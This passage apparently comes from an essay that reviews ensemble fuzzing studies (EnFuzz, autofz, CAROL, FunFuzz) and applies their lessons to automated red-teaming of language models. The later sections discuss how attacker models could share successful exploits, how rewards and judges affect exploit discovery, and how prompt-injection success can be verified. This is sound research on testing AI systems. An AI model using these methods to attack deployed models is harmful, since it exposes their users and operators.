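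*EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018; presented at USENIX Security 2019) compared mixed teams of fuzzers with copies of one fuzzer. Each fuzzer keeps its own search method and its own queue of inputs. When it finds an input that reaches new code or causes a new crash, it adds a copy to a common pool. Every two minutes, a monitor passes useful inputs on to the other fuzzers.

They use a small program to illustrate the benefit of exchanging inputs between fuzzers. The program crashes only if its two inputs contain two particular phrases. Suppose one fuzzer guesses the first phrase and another guesses the second. If they run separately and combine their results only at the end, they miss the crash, because neither got past both checks. If they exchange inputs while running, each can combine the phrase it guessed with the one the other found.

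The main test used 24 programs from Google's benchmark. Every team had four processor cores for 24 hours, and the researchers repeated the test ten times. Copies of a single fuzzer exchanged inputs, just as the mixed teams did. AFLFast and FairFuzz are modified versions of AFL. libFuzzer measures coverage differently, and Radamsa generates inputs from sample files without examining the program.

| Team on four cores | Exchanges inputs | Bugs found |
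|---|---|---|
| Four copies of AFL | Yes | 34 |
| Four copies of libFuzzer | Yes | 37 |
| Two copies of AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz | No | 12 |
| Two copies of AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz | Yes | 37 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, libFuzzer | Yes | 53 |
| AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer, Radamsa | Yes | 60 |

The most varied team of fuzzers found 60 bugs. No single fuzzer found more than 37, and the worst, AFLFast, found 25. In a separate test on 15 real-world targets, a mixed team found 60 previously unknown bugs, while no single fuzzer found more than 35.

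The team of AFL and its close relatives found only three more bugs than four copies of AFL. When the team's fuzzers did not exchange inputs, they found a third as many bugs as when they did. The large gains came from adding fuzzers that worked differently.

Much of the advantage also came from having a suitable fuzzer for each program. For example, copies of libFuzzer found four bugs in one networking program where copies of AFL found none. A tester who knew in advance which single fuzzer to copy for each program would have found 53 bugs in total. The best mixed team found only seven more.

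AFL found seven bugs on one core and 34 on four. This rise is puzzling because it is much steeper than Böhme and Falk's law would imply, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues don't explain it. The comparisons between teams with four cores don't depend on the single-core figures, but it would be good for another group to repeat them.

### When a mixed team does worse

Later work is less favourable to fixed teams. *autofz* (2023) compared its own adaptive system with one of the EnFuzz combinations, a fixed team of four fuzzers, on a second benchmark, giving each 24 hours of processor time. The adaptive system, which shifts time between fuzzers according to their recent progress, outperformed the fixed team by 84%. On Google's benchmark, it had been about equal to a fixed team. However, the adaptive system could choose from six fuzzers, and the team that found 60 bugs couldn't be tested on the second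 benchmark because it didn't support libFuzzer.

Adding a fuzzer to a team can also make the team perform worse. When *autofz* added AFL to a team of five on a program where AFL is relatively weak, coverage fell, even though the system gave AFL only 8% of the fuzzing time.

A more direct challenge comes from *CAROL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used nine programs with known bugs to test three existing systems that divide time among several fuzzers. The systems found 28.4 to 29.0 bugs on average, while choosing the best of six fuzzers for each program in hindsight would have found 32.0. The best EnFuzz team, by contrast, narrowly beat this kind of hindsight choice.

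CAROL, their own system, found 34.2. It uses information about each fuzzer's current situation, including how long the fuzzer has waited and whether it is stuck, and CAROL's advantage disappeared when the researchers removed this information. Recent success alone was a poor guide, because the fuzzers' ranking in one period hardly predicted their ranking in the next. A mixed team can still win, but its time may have to be divided well among the fuzzers. The best fuzzer in hindsight is also a demanding standard, since a tester with a new program doesn't know which fuzzer will do best.

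The closest parallel to red-teaming comes from fuzzers that use language models. *FunFuzz* (2026) tested independent copies of one such fuzzer, Fuzz4All, on compilers. On C, the copies overlapped so much that adding them made the results worse. On C++, they covered about 294,000 lines of one compiler in 24 hours, compared with about 254,000 for a single copy. FunFuzz's own search method improved coverage more than the extra copies did, reaching 323,000 lines with a single search and 333,000 with five cooperating searches.

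### Exchanging finds without becoming alike

The fuzzers in EnFuzz share what they find but keep separate search methods, which corresponds to sharing experience without sharing parameters. *ATLANTIS* (2025) still uses this approach. It merges inputs from several fuzzers and from language models, removes duplicates, and sends the combined collection back to all the fuzzers.

The analogy is imperfect, because a fuzzer uses another's input only as a starting point. AFL's search method doesn't change when AFL receives libFuzzer's inputs. But if a language-model attacker trains on another attacker's transcripts, its parameters change, and the two may end up writing the same attacks. To copy EnFuzz more closely, a developer could keep the attackers' parameters separate and put each one's successful attacks in the others' prompts as material to vary, but leave them out of the others' training data.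 OpenAI does something similar when it gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented.

Fuzzers can also share partial progress, not just finished attacks. On Google's benchmark, the best EnFuzz team covered 271,408 paths through the code and found 60 bugs, about 4,500 paths per bug, so most of the useful inputs were partial progress. If a red-teaming attacker receives only 1 for success and 0 for failure, promising failures score the same as hopeless ones, so it has much less to share. Graded scores from a judge would help, but they don't show which part of the target an attack has reached.

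### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike these attackers, fuzzers don't learn policies, though some use past results to decide which inputs to alter and how, as Liu, Xu and colleagues describe. A coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't need to keep an input that only repeats an old find, but an attacker rewarded for success gets full reward for a repeat, so training can make its rare exploits even rarer. If the nine exploits at 1% in the earlier example fell to 0.1%, 20 runs would find only 1.2 exploits on average instead of 2.6. Evidence from fuzzing may therefore understate how many exploits copies of a trained attacker would miss. However, training can also make a weak exploit work better, which rerunning a fuzzer can't do.

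A crash is also easier to verify than a harmful response. A tester can run the same input again and see whether the program fails in the same place. The judge of a harmful response can be wrong, and its errors matter most for rare exploits, which are the main reason to run more copies. If an exploit works once in 1,000 attempts and the judge mistakes 1% of failures for successes, there will be about ten false successes for every real one. Some prompt injections are easier to verify, since a program can check whether an agent sent a file or deleted a directory.

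Counting distinct weaknesses is harder still. Even for crashes, researchers have to decide which ones have the same cause. Chen, Jiang and colleagues treated two crashes as the same bug if the program failed in the same function, while *autofz* compared the last three function calls. A language model's harmful response includes no similar record of where the failure occurred, so researchers have to group attacks by strategy, and those labels are uncertain.
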